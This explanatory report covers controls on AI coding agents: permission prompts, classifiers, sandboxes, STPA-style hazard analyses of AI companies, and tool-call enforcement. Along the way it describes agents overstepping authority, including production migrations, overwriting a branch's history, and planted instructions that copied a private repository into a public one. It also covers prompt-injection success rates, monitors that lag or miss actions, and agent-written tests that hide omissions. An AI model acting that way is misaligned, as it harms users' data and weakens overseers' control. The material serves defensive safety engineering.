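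Anthropic has published figures that can be used to estimate how often two controls on coding agents miss the same dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and Claude Code's classifier blocked 937. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it caught. Both controls missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if their misses had been independent. The overlap adds little to the number missed by both because the testers caught so few commands overall, but it suggests that some dangerous commands are hard for both people and classifiers to recognise.

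### Owner, enforcement point and check

A company should assign three jobs separately for each constraint. The *policy owner* decides what the constraint means and keeps it up to date. The *enforcement point* stops actions that would break it. The *check* is where somebody finds out whether the constraint has held. A statement like "the harness handles production safety" does not distinguish between these jobs.

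*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes FORGE, an agent system that separates written policies, a reference monitor and an observability service. A company also has to make a named person or team responsible for the policies, because tables, departments and credentials change, and a correct rule can become wrong without anyone editing it.

If nobody clearly owns a policy, the people it inconveniences may end up rewriting it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands without a permission prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The harness enforces these rules as written, but they may no longer match the company's policy. Administrators can set some rules centrally to prevent this.

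A check on whether an enforcement point is working should use information from a different source. A deny rule that has blocked nothing for a month may be working well, or someone may have switched it off, and its own log might look the same in both cases. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender usually needs to know whether the recipient acted on it. Similarly, a backup program's "completed" message confirms only that the program finished, so someone has to restore the data to find out whether the backup is usable.

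The table places the eight constraints from the migration example. It assumes that the shop also employs a database administrator.

| Constraint | Policy owner | Enforcement point | Where compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test work leaves production unchanged | Engineering manager | Service: production rejects every credential that agents can reach | A scheduled attempt to write to an empty production table with the agent's credential, which must fail |
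| 2. Every production record is restorable | Database administrator | Service: a separate account holds the backups and refuses to delete the last one that passed a trial | A monthly restoration into an empty database |
| 3. Records stay until everyone who depends on them agrees | Engineering manager, with a named contact in each department | Service: only a separate deletion job can remove records, and it requires the recorded agreements | A comparison of the database's deletion log with the agreements |
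| 4. A structural change finishes or leaves no trace | Database administrator | Service: the database runs the change as one transaction, which it reverses on failure | Pipeline: a trial that interrupts the change halfway on a copy |
| 5. Whoever decides knows which database the command will reach | Engineering manager | Harness: it asks the database for its identity and holds the command until it has shown the answer | A trial with a deliberately mislabelled settings file |
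| 6. An approval covers one command; a refusal covers every route | Engineering manager | Harness for single-use approvals; service for refusals, through a credential that cannot delete | An attempt to make a refused deletion through the migration tool |
| 7. Missing records are back before an order goes astray | Database administrator | Service: an alarm suspends the credential; organisation: the person on call restores the records | A timed rehearsal |
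| 8. After a permanent loss, the shop rebuilds the orders and keeps agents out | Engineering manager | Organisation: staff rebuild the orders; service: agents' credentials stay revoked until the manager issues new ones | A comparison of the rebuilt orders with payment records by someone outside the repair |

The service layer appears in seven of the eight rows because the database and its accounts are the last components a command passes through before it changes the data. All the agent's routes converge there, and an agent with a narrow credential can't alter the rules. This protection depends on the shop keeping administrators' passwords off the agent's machine. If a settings file contains one, as it did in the example, the agent can act as the administrator and most of the controls in the column fail. Relying on the service layer for so many constraints could therefore make it a common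 cause of failure.

Constraint 5 is harder to place. It is meant to inform a decision, so it has to be enforced where that decision is made, which is in the harness. The harness usually runs on the developer's machine, where the agent's shell can reach it. This placement therefore passes the independence test only if the harness or the operating system prevents the agent from editing the harness's files.

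For constraint 7, the deadline for restoring deleted data depends on the shop's routine. If the warehouse prints its packing lists at six each morning, data deleted at midnight must be restored within six hours. If restoration takes four hours, that leaves two for the alarm to go off and the person on call to respond, and the rehearsal should test whether that is enough. Suspending the credential is quick enough to prevent further deletions but does not restore what has already been deleted.

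Constraint 3 depends most on people, because the deletion job can require agreement from the finance department only if somebody has listed finance among the table's users. If finance is missing from the list, the job will delete the refund records even if every technical component works correctly.

### Fixed limits, the model's judgement, or every layer

Engineers who accept all six tests may still disagree about where to spend most of their effort. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for deterministic limits enforced by something independent of the agent, because model-based safeguards only make violations less likely, a persistent attacker may need only one success, and some losses are unacceptable even at low probability. For example, if a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous commands and its misses are independent, there is a 63% chance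 that at least one of 100 such commands gets through. A database set to refuse every deletion from the agent's account lets one through only if it has a bug or is misconfigured.

*ConfGuard* (2026) calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant defence pattern for agents. One of its examples, CaMeL, derives a plan from the user's trusted request and runs it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL comes with an argument for its security and solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. The remaining 23% are a rough indication of how many tasks an agent can fail to complete under strict controls.

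The main objection to fixed limits is that somebody has to specify them in advance. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in return for stronger assurances, and they confine their proposal to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. A coding agent with a shell is about as general as an agent can be. Limits also need maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, and the users who allowed every Python program presumably did so because they were tired of answering prompts. The objection is strongest against rules that depend on meaning, such as "delete only what nobody needs", and much weaker against "agents cannot delete production records", which is easy to state however general the agent is.

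A model can decline a harmful action that nobody thought to prohibit, because its context includes the developer's request, the code and the results of earlier commands. Training can also make a large difference, one that few changes to a harness could match. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in July 2026, with permission prompts bypassed and no other safeguard, and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

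Those results also show the weakness of this approach. The protection belongs to a particular model, so the shop would lose or gain it by switching supplier. That protection also may not extend to other kinds of error. The attacks tested resistance to hostile instructions, but the agent in the migration example received none and was trying to help. Anthropic's incident log includes agents attempting migrations against a production database, which the company attributes to overeagerness.

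Adding a second model as a judge helps but does not remove the difficulty. In an evaluation that Anthropic published in March 2026, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its authority. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which does not clearly authorise overwriting the branch's history. Here too, the endpoint has the missing fact, and a more capable classifier may not be able to recover what the user never said.

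The argument for using every layer is that they can cover one another's weaknesses. In Claude Code's automatic mode, one component scans incoming text for hostile instructions and warns the agent. The classifier, which never receives that text, then judges the agent's actions. An attack has to evade the scan, mislead the agent and produce an action that the classifier judges harmless. In Trajectory Labs' tests, none of the 720 attacks on each Anthropic model succeeded in this mode, although the models had resisted nearly all of them without it.

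The main objection to adding layers is that they may provide less protection than people suppose while making everyone less careful. This is partly because several layers can fail from the same cause. People may also stop checking, as the programmers at M.I.T. did, because they believe a lower layer has already checked. A developer may approve a command because they expect the database to reject it, while the administrator leaves the permission in place because they expect the developer to read the prompt.

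To guard against losses it cannot undo, the shop should therefore have at least one component that passes all six tests without help from the others, and should test that component with the others switched off. Training, instructions and approval prompts can then reduce how often an agent runs into the limit this component enforces. They can also handle the many smaller errors for which a hard limit would do more harm than the errors themselves.

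## An STPA study of coding agents inside an AI company

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues analysed a company that develops frontier AI models and whose staff use those models as coding agents. This is a harder case than an online shop with one developer and one agent. Agents at such a company can change shared code and infrastructure, and potentially the pipelines that train and evaluate their successors.

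The study, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, is about *loss of control* in internal deployment. Carlucci and colleagues use the term for a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Buggy code and ordinary security lapses count only if they help cause that state.

Outsiders have no full diagram of how any AI company controls its coding agents, so the researchers modelled a generic company from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies' reports on particular models, and recent laws. They gave the generic company a reasonable set of safeguards. It monitors agents' sessions, people ordinarily review code before merging it, and agents usually need approval for commands outside a permitted list. At least some agents run in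 a sandbox, and employees can report worrying behaviour. The researchers wanted to know whether serious risks remain despite these safeguards. They describe what could go wrong in a company built this way and make no claims about any real one.

The researchers decided against estimating probabilities. There is no accepted way to break loss of control into steps with measurable likelihoods, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are still immature. Fault trees and similar methods were also a poor fit because they start from component failures. The researchers instead chose three methods that analyze interactions: STECA to find gaps in the published rules, STPA to find how the controls could fail, and FRAM to find how working controls could weaken in normal use.

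### Reading published frameworks as a design

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for analyzing systems that are still concepts and lack the details a full STPA needs. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) introduced it. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applied it to a planned American system in which aircraft would follow computed paths from gate to gate.

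The analyst goes through the concept document and decides which part of a control loop each passage describes: a controller, an actuator that carries out commands, a sensor, or the process under control. The analyst then joins the loops into a control structure and checks whether someone is responsible for each safety constraint, whether every controller has the goal, means and feedback it needs, and whether controllers that share a process could give it contradictory commands.

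In the air traffic concept, controllers on the ground had to keep aircraft on their assigned paths and keep them apart. Those duties conflict if an aircraft's path leads towards another aircraft, so Fleming and Leveson added a requirement that separation takes precedence. A conventional hazard analysis of the same concept had given "Human error" as the cause of a controller's mistake, which gives a designer very little information.

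No frontier AI company publishes a concept document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. They turned it into a table with 21 rows, each recording a controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. The model has 15 controllers: five AI systems (such as the monitors that read agents' sessions), four pieces of infrastructure (such as the sandbox) and six human roles (such as code reviewer). Where the sources lacked the information, they entered "absent" instead of guessing, except for practices so standard that their omission from the sources doesn't suggest a company lacks them.

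The study produced about 50 findings. The public record is fairly detailed on monitoring, access control and code review, and most of the findings in those areas concern quantities, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. The record has much less detail on who sets the rules and who coordinates the people applying them.

Four actions have no named controller: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model in which the company has lost confidence, and reporting safety incidents to the regulator. Somebody may well do all four without the company having said so publicly. The risk assessment and the incident reports are legal duties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must send the state a summary of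 any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The company still has to assign that duty to a person or team.

The study's sources do not include Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53, which by its own description covers how the company responds to safety incidents. The study may therefore list an owner as missing when Anthropic has named one elsewhere.

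Another gap is that the sources do not identify who writes the rules for four enforcement mechanisms they otherwise describe well: access control, the list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and the sandbox. In the terms used for the online shop, the generic company has enforcement points without policy owners. Code review would not make up for this, because a reviewer judges one change at a time. If a company adds one command to the permitted list each week, each for a sensible reason, the list has 52 more commands after a year, and perhaps nobody has asked what an agent could do by combining them.

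The last of the three main patterns is that the sources identify who can expand deployment but nobody who can pull back a model already in use. Safety executives may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues overstate the pattern when they report finding nobody with the authority to reduce deployment. Another row of their table gives the executive safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope, so the officer can set limits as part of decisions about scaling.

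Recent changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the frameworks in the study, bear on the narrower version. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. It kept an officer who oversees compliance. In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) said it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. The clarification refers only to the company as a whole, so outsiders still cannot tell who would decide to pause.

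Such gaps are harder to interpret in a running company than in a concept for air traffic control, where designers who find that nobody is responsible for separating aircraft can easily fix the flaw before the system exists. If outsiders cannot tell who maintains an AI company's list of permitted commands, the flaw may be in the company or only in what it publishes. Carlucci and colleagues tried to narrow this down by comparing each requirement with research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, then marking it as evidenced, violated or unknown. They turned each unknown into a request for disclosure. They do not report how many requirements fell into each group, so it is unclear how often they found evidence of a violation. A company that applied STECA to itself could settle most of the unknowns by asking its own staff.

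### Three controllers and seven commands

In their STPA analysis, Carlucci and colleagues defined six losses to the company: intellectual property, the integrity of ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure and code. They left out losses to society, which they treat as a separate stakeholder with a larger system of its own. They concentrated on intellectual property and human control. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which they cite, had focused on the loss of intellectual property.

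They derived eight hazards from these losses, two of which are important for what follows. H-4 is that safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. H-6 is that agents work faster than the people and systems overseeing them can detect a problem and intervene.

The control structure has three controllers above the company's codebase. A safety and security team can stop an agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer can stop the agent, send it commands by chat and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs shell commands. Checking these seven control actions against STPA's four types of unsafe control action gave 22 unsafe control actions, such as an engineer failing to remove permissions the task doesn't need.

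All 22 belong to three of the types, because the researchers entered nothing under "stopped too soon or applied too long" for any of the seven actions. This is reasonable for a stop command, which has no duration, but not for a shell command, which can stop partway and leave work half-finished, like the replacement of orders in the online shop example.

Some of the links to hazards are also hard to follow. The study lists stopping an agent that is working normally as unsafe because it leads to H-4 or to H-5, the hazard that an agent has a task beyond what anyone has validated it for. It is unclear how a needless stop would cause either. A more obvious danger is that the stop interrupts the agent halfway through a change and leaves the code or data damaged. The study includes a scenario of this kind, but none of its eight hazards covers damaged code or data, so the researchers should have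 gone back and added one.

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate candidate loss scenarios in Thomas's four classes for each unsafe control action. They checked the roughly 250 results and found them too detailed to be useful, so they had a separate instance of the model group them into more general archetypes. They report about 30 archetypes, although their table lists 35. In ten of the 35, the controller has correct feedback but makes the wrong decision. In nine the feedback is bad, in seven the command does not get through properly, and in nine the process does not respond as it should.

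Many of the archetypes would be familiar in any large organisation. Two controllers each assume that the other is handling a problem. A team overreacts to one incident and becomes too quick to stop harmless work, and people then take its later commands less seriously. An engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent keeps its access for a while because an older credential is still valid. The engineer's screen may correctly show the new policy, but to enforce it the service has to check the current permission at each request, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

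The links between archetypes and unsafe actions contain at least one probable error. Five archetypes are attached to the entry for an agent that "does not write code" when an engineer has given it a valid task. One of them describes new code that is safe alone but creates a vulnerability in combination with the existing system, which can only happen if the agent has written code. All five fit better with the entry for writing vulnerable code, which has only one archetype of its own, so the two labels were probably swapped. The mistake is easy to correct, but it matters because readers use these links to check an STPA. The researchers warn that a language model's help can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they describe the archetypes as candidates rather than a complete list.

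### A stop command that arrives too late

Carlucci and colleagues discuss UCA-4.3a at greatest length. In this entry, the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced dangerous or harmful output. Their table connects the entry to four archetypes: the company's procedures may delay a correct decision, the warning may arrive late, the warning may arrive on time but be lost among routine alerts, or automated systems may pick up the harmful output before the stop command arrives.

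These can all occur in one incident. Suppose an agent submits a change that accidentally removes an access check. A colleague approves and merges it after 8 minutes, and the deployment system puts it into production 20 minutes after submission. Meanwhile, the monitoring system flags the session, but the alert waits 12 minutes behind routine ones. An analyst needs 5 minutes to recognise the problem, a manager takes 10 to approve stopping the agent, and the command takes 1. The agent stops after 28 minutes, 8 minutes after the faulty code reached production, even though every component worked and everybody made the right decision.

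Letting the analyst act without the manager would not prevent the deployment, even though it would stop the agent beforehand, after 18 minutes. By then the change would have been in the shared code for 10 minutes, and the deployment system would release it whether or not the agent was still running. Someone would have to halt the deployment, and none of the seven control actions does that.

The entry's wording makes this difficulty hard to see, because "after" the agent has produced harmful output could mean before the merge, between the merge and the deployment, or later. As with Thomas's robotic arm that captures a vehicle "too early", a more precise context would be more useful to an engineer, such as "the safety team stops the agent after the deployment system has accepted its change".

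The hazard links have a gap here too. Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop to H-4 (mismatched safeguards) in their main discussion, and in the full table they add excess permissions and the lack of independent checking. They do not link it to H-6 (oversight slower than the agent). An engineer who followed the links from UCA-4.3a to the matching constraints would therefore miss the one on timing.

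That constraint, SC-6a, needs rewriting anyway. It requires the time for detection and intervention to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". But a time cannot be shorter than a velocity, in the same way that 20 minutes cannot be shorter than 50 kilometres per hour. Like the time condition in the enforcement test, the constraint has to compare two times, both measured from the moment the agent acts:

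*time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene < time until the harm is irreversible*

In the example, the left side is 12 + 5 + 10 + 1 = 28 minutes. If releasing the code for even a moment would expose customers' data, the right side is 20 minutes and the company has violated the constraint. If the only harm is an error the company can reverse within a day, 28 minutes is fast enough. The constraint therefore has to apply to each kind of action separately, and no single response time is fast enough for all of them.

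Velocity still matters because it affects how long an alert waits. Suppose agents cause 12 alerts an hour and analysts can clear 10. The backlog grows by 2 alerts an hour, so after eight hours 16 alerts are waiting and a new one will wait 96 minutes. So the company needs a second condition, that over any long period analysts can clear alerts at least as fast as agents cause them. Otherwise the wait keeps growing, and the left side of the first condition grows with it.

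The study's follow-up constraint is to slow the agents down or hold back their output if oversight falls behind. The two conditions show why the company may need to do both. Halving the agents' speed would cut the alerts to about 6 an hour and let the analysts catch up, but would do little to stop a single deletion that takes seconds. Holding every change for 60 minutes would leave time to catch the faulty one in the example. But if the backlog kept growing, an alert's wait would lengthen by 12 minutes every hour and, with the other 16 minutes unchanged, the hold would be too short in less than four hours.

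### Harm from ordinary variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for cases where, unlike with the late stop command, there is no specific event to examine. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed it on the view that things go right and wrong in basically the same way. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, on the method's website, explains that people never have unlimited time, staff or information, so they constantly adjust how they work. These approximate adjustments usually help, and one alone is rarely large enough to cause an accident. But several can reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls *resonance*.

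An analyst using FRAM describes a system as a set of activities, called functions, and records how the output of each affects the others. Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. In the first four, a developer works with an agent, the agent writes and runs code, the review and deployment process merges the code, and a monitoring team examines agents' sessions. The other two, providing infrastructure and setting policies and permissions, are background functions. The researchers then considered what would happen if several functions were at the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

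In the resulting map, the policy function influences all four main activities through the agent's standing instructions, its permissions, the review rules and the alert thresholds. The decision to merge depends on four sources: the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules, and the monitoring system's risk score. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that happens after a session, so the score may arrive after the code has been merged. Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from the map.

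They call the broadest one *correlated control drift*. Over weeks and months, a company makes exceptions to its permission rules and removes alerts that have never caught anything. It leaves review requirements unchanged while the number of pull requests rises. Each decision is reasonable, but they all reduce the margin for error. They also all respond to the same pressures, mainly the wish to work faster, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agents.

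Suppose a company has five reviewers who each spend ten hours a week on reviews, and its agents and developers submit 100 pull requests a week. The reviewers have 30 minutes for each pull request. If submissions triple, they have 10 minutes, even though nobody decided to make reviews less thorough and a person must still approve every merge. If the company has also widened the agents' permissions and removed quiet alerts in the same months, more mistakes reach the reviewers just as they have less time to notice them. The pressure to work faster is then a common cause of weaker permissions, alerts and reviews.

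*Model swap discontinuity* is a more abrupt change in the agents' behaviour that occurs when a company upgrades to a new model. The monitoring system's thresholds and the reviewers' expectations still fit the old model. Even if the new model is better on average, it may make mistakes that nobody has learned to look for.

The pattern that Carlucci and colleagues call *codebase saturation* takes longer. Agents read existing code, tests and documentation before they write more, and over months earlier agents produce a growing share of that material. An agent's habits can then become part of the standard by which people and programs judge its work. For example, if an agent tends to leave out a check for expired passwords and also writes the tests, the tests will pass without the check, and a reviewer who compares new code with old will think the omission is normal.

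*Rationale-anchored review* can happen within a single pull request. The reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with its code. A reviewer who first reads "removed a redundant permission check" will tend to look for confirmation that the check was redundant, and may not ask whether it was. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers too, so giving people more time would not be enough. Anthropic addressed a similar problem by hiding the agent's own messages from Claude Code's classifier. A company could let reviewers record a first judgement before they open the explanation, although they would sometimes waste time working out what the agent could have told them.

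These patterns are plausible, but the study contains no observations of them. FRAM is meant for examining how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how companies intend the work to be done. They say that determining whether controls are drifting, or how strongly explanations influence reviewers, would require data over time that only the companies have.

They also had to adapt FRAM, which normally assumes that technology varies little and people vary a lot. A coding agent's behavior varies much like a person's, but it works at machine speed. A more serious limitation is that FRAM assumes everyone is trying to do their job well, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. None of the four patterns requires such an agent. The researchers dropped two other patterns, one because the company's assumed safeguards made it unrealistic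 and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

Carlucci and colleagues correctly conclude that testing the model alone would not have revealed these problems, but model tests are not designed to examine how many pull requests a reviewer gets. Comparing the three methods with an ordinary security audit, which also covers permissions and approvals, would better show what the methods add.

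### Which component would enforce the constraints

The study's STPA diagram is too coarse for a company deciding where to put its controls. It shows a shell command as a single link from the agent to the codebase. A real command passes through the harness, perhaps a sandbox, and then a service that checks a credential, and any of these might stop it. The diagram also omits code review as a control action. Carlucci and colleagues list merging AI-written code without effective independent checking as a hazard, but none of their seven control actions is a decision to approve or merge code.

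The study treats the review, monitoring and access systems as parts of larger control loops, because a diagram showing every component would have been too dense for exploratory work. This simplification makes general problems easier to see, such as the slow path from an alert to a stop command. But it also leaves most of the constraints, including the one on mismatched safeguards, assigned to "the system" rather than to a particular controller.

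The study's STECA table contains many of the missing components. It lists the sandbox, the mechanism that restricts commands, the access controls, the automated tests and the human reviewer separately, each with its own action. Carlucci and colleagues ran STECA and STPA in parallel for practical reasons, but they recommend running STECA first in future so that it can inform STPA. With the components separated, the eight hazards could be divided among the layers roughly as follows, though this division is not part of the study.

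| Hazard | Possible enforcement point | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: An agent has more permissions than its task requires | Service: credentials cover one task and then expire | Decide what the task requires |
| H-2: AI-written output goes in without effective independent checking | Pipeline: the repository blocks a merge until a second person approves it | Review the change thoroughly |
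| H-3: Automated systems alone filter the monitoring data that people receive | Service: a separate account holds complete logs, which auditors can read directly | Read a sample of unfiltered sessions |
| H-4: Safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | Harness: it runs only model versions on an approved list | Test the safeguards with each new version |
| H-5: An agent has a task beyond what anyone has validated it for | Harness: it opens only repositories approved for agents | Recognise an unsuitable task in an approved repository |
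| H-6: Agents work faster than overseers can respond | Pipeline and service: they hold changes and deletions for longer than the measured response time | Respond before the hold ends |
| H-7: An AI system influences the criteria or tools for its own evaluation | Pipeline: agents' accounts cannot change protected tests | Write the protected tests and keep them up to date |
| H-8: Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Pipeline: it blocks a release that fails a rollback trial | Keep essential work going while agents are off |

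The enforcement points differ in how much of each hazard they cover. A service can guarantee that a credential expires without anyone having to act. A repository can guarantee that a second person clicked "approve", but not that the person read the code, so the technical control covers the smaller part of H-2. For H-5, a list of approved repositories is only a rough substitute, because the same repository can contain both a spelling mistake and a flaw in the login system.

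The model layer is not in the middle column because it fails the independence test. Still, an agent that recognises an unsuitable task and says so would help with H-5, the hazard the harness can do least about.

These controls need policy owners too. If nobody updates the list of approved models, developers will either be stuck with old ones or get used to asking for exceptions. This happens gradually, so an annual check that the controls exist would probably miss it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how the controls perform over time: the share of agent activity that is monitored, the time the company takes to act on an alert, the number of agents' pull requests relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules. A company could use these measurements to set limits in advance. For instance, it could make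 every exception expire after 30 days unless the policy owner renews it, so that exceptions don't accumulate without somebody deciding to keep them.

Detailed figures could also help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. They do not rank the hazards, because estimating severity and likelihood would require incident histories and operating data that are not public. A company with those records would have to rank them itself. It could reasonably start with irreversible actions that do their harm in less time than the company's measured response time.

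## STPA studies of agent tools and production software

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a whole company and assigned most of their constraints to "the system". Doshi and colleagues analysed a much smaller system, an agent that manages one person's calendar, and derived rules that a program could check before each tool call.

### From a private appointment to a formal rule

The calendar agent resolves clashes whenever its user changes the calendar. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague called Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then sends a notification that mentions the treatment, even though nobody attacked it and all its tools worked.

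To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues list everyone with a stake in the agent, including the other people at a meeting, and ask what each of them values. Inverting the values gives the losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another is a late notification. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause these losses, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. The calendar agent gets two:

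- REQ1: A notification contains only the essential details of the event. Private information, such as a personal reason for the change, stays out unless the user authorises it.
- REQ2: Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies the other attendees.

The paper's analysis is mostly the first step of STPA. It has no control structure for the calendar agent and no table of unsafe control actions, and both would have been useful. A control structure would have made it obvious that the user approved a new meeting time but never saw the email.

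A program cannot check whether information is "private" or a message "prompt", so the next step replaces these words with conditions on data and tool calls. SPEC1, the formal version of REQ1, requires an event's details to be hidden from everyone who is not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must exclude whatever must not be shared with its recipient. Bob is not attending the treatment, so the agent may not send him its title or a paraphrase such as "a medical appointment". SPEC2 requires the agent to send one email to every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

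The translation changes both requirements. SPEC1 is stricter than REQ1 because it also forbids revealing a lunch that the user would happily mention to Bob. SPEC2 is weaker than REQ2 in one respect, because an email that gives the wrong new time would satisfy it.

For enforcement, Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers.

| Tier | What happens to a tool call or a sequence of calls | Calendar example |
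|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The enforcing program refuses it | Private data goes into an email |
| Mustlist | The enforcing program requires it | One email to each attendee follows every change |
| Allowlist | It goes ahead without a question to the user | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | It waits for the user's answer | An email that would include private information |

The tiers let a developer save the user's attention for decisions that could lead to a loss. But they need an order of precedence, because the blocklist and confirmation examples cover the same email. If the program applied refusals first, as Claude Code does with its deny rules, the user could never authorise that email.

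The mustlist is also harder to enforce than the other tiers. A program between the agent and its tools can refuse a call, but if the agent moves the meeting and stops without sending the email, there is no call to refuse. The program would have to send the email itself, or the harness would have to keep the task open until the agent sent it.

Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a conservative option, blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and SPEC2 then requires it to send an email that this rule forbids. Their other suggestion, hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, avoids the conflict.

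### What the labels and the Alloy check add

The program that enforces SPEC1 needs a record of which data is private and which tools can send it elsewhere. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, has only a few optional annotations for this purpose. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory. Each tool's provider would state what the tool can do (read, write or execute, for example), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The program could then refuse to pass data labelled "private" to a tool labelled "external write". If a label is "unsure", the program prompts the user.

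The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Their model contains the tools, the messages between them, the labels, and a precise definition of a leak. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. It found none after the researchers added the rules, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify people.

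This is good evidence that the rules are compatible and still let the agent do its work. The check covers only sequences up to the chosen length, so with a limit of ten steps it would miss a leak that needed eleven. It also assumes that the labels are correct and the enforcement is perfect. It did not use a language model or a real calendar, and in January 2026 the policy engine that would intercept real tool calls was still future work.

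Wrong labels are a serious weakness in practice. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested several ways of controlling tool calls on real MCP services, and all of them released a secret when the label on its source was missing or wrong. Two of the stricter policies also blocked an unrelated note because the agent had read something sensitive earlier, much as the conservative calendar rule would. Speed was less of a problem, since one controller added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds without it.

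Doshi and colleagues expect that a company can trust the labels on tools it builds itself. For other tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels. Under the enforcement test, the policy engine would have the goal, the action and the model, but its observation would be only as reliable as the provider's label.

### Later implementations, and the problem of the shell

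Three members of the same team have since tested enforcement at the tool boundary on working agents. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service. They judged that ordinary program logic could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements. Of those, 95% needed only a simple check, usually on the arguments of a tool call. For example, an airline's booking system can refuse to cancel a flight that has already departed, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

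When the requirements were only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can use a refusal to identify what went wrong and try something permitted, instead of finishing with a wrong result. At least for narrow agents, these results remove the objection that strict limits reduce the number of tasks completed.

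The study supports checks at the tool boundary more than the label scheme. About 70% of the requirements (95% of 74%) needed only simple checks, so information-flow labels would have added little. The requirements also came from the benchmarks. In a new system, someone has to identify them first, and Doshi and colleagues use STPA for this.

Both studies cover only agents with narrow tasks, whereas Hong and colleagues class Claude Code as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Labeling is harder for a general-purpose agent. A program can check the recipient, title and body of an email call against rules, but a shell command may be just the name of a script that the agent wrote a minute ago, which doesn't show what the script will do.

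Suppose the agent at the online shop reads a settings file that contains a password, and the harness labels the contents as private. The agent then tries to run the tests in the shell. An accurate label would mark the shell as able to read, write, execute and send data anywhere. Under the rule against passing private data to such a tool, the harness would have to block the tests and every later shell command in the task, because the password is still in the model's context. If the harness asked for confirmation instead, and the agent ran 40 more commands, the developer would get 40 prompts and probably stop reading them.

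The shop could replace the shell with narrower tools, such as "run the tests" and "apply this migration to the test database", whose labels could be precise. Or it could run the shell in a sandbox without network access, which would make the label "cannot send data out" true of every command. Even then, the agent could write the password into a source file and push the file to a public repository through another tool. To prevent this, the data's label would have to stay with it on disk, and an MCP server's tool descriptions do not ensure that.

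Labels work better for the parts of a coding agent's job that resemble email. Doshi and colleagues mention a case where planted instructions led an agent to read a private GitHub repository and publish its contents in a public one. Both repositories have names and known visibility, so a rule against copying from private to public would be easy to state and check.

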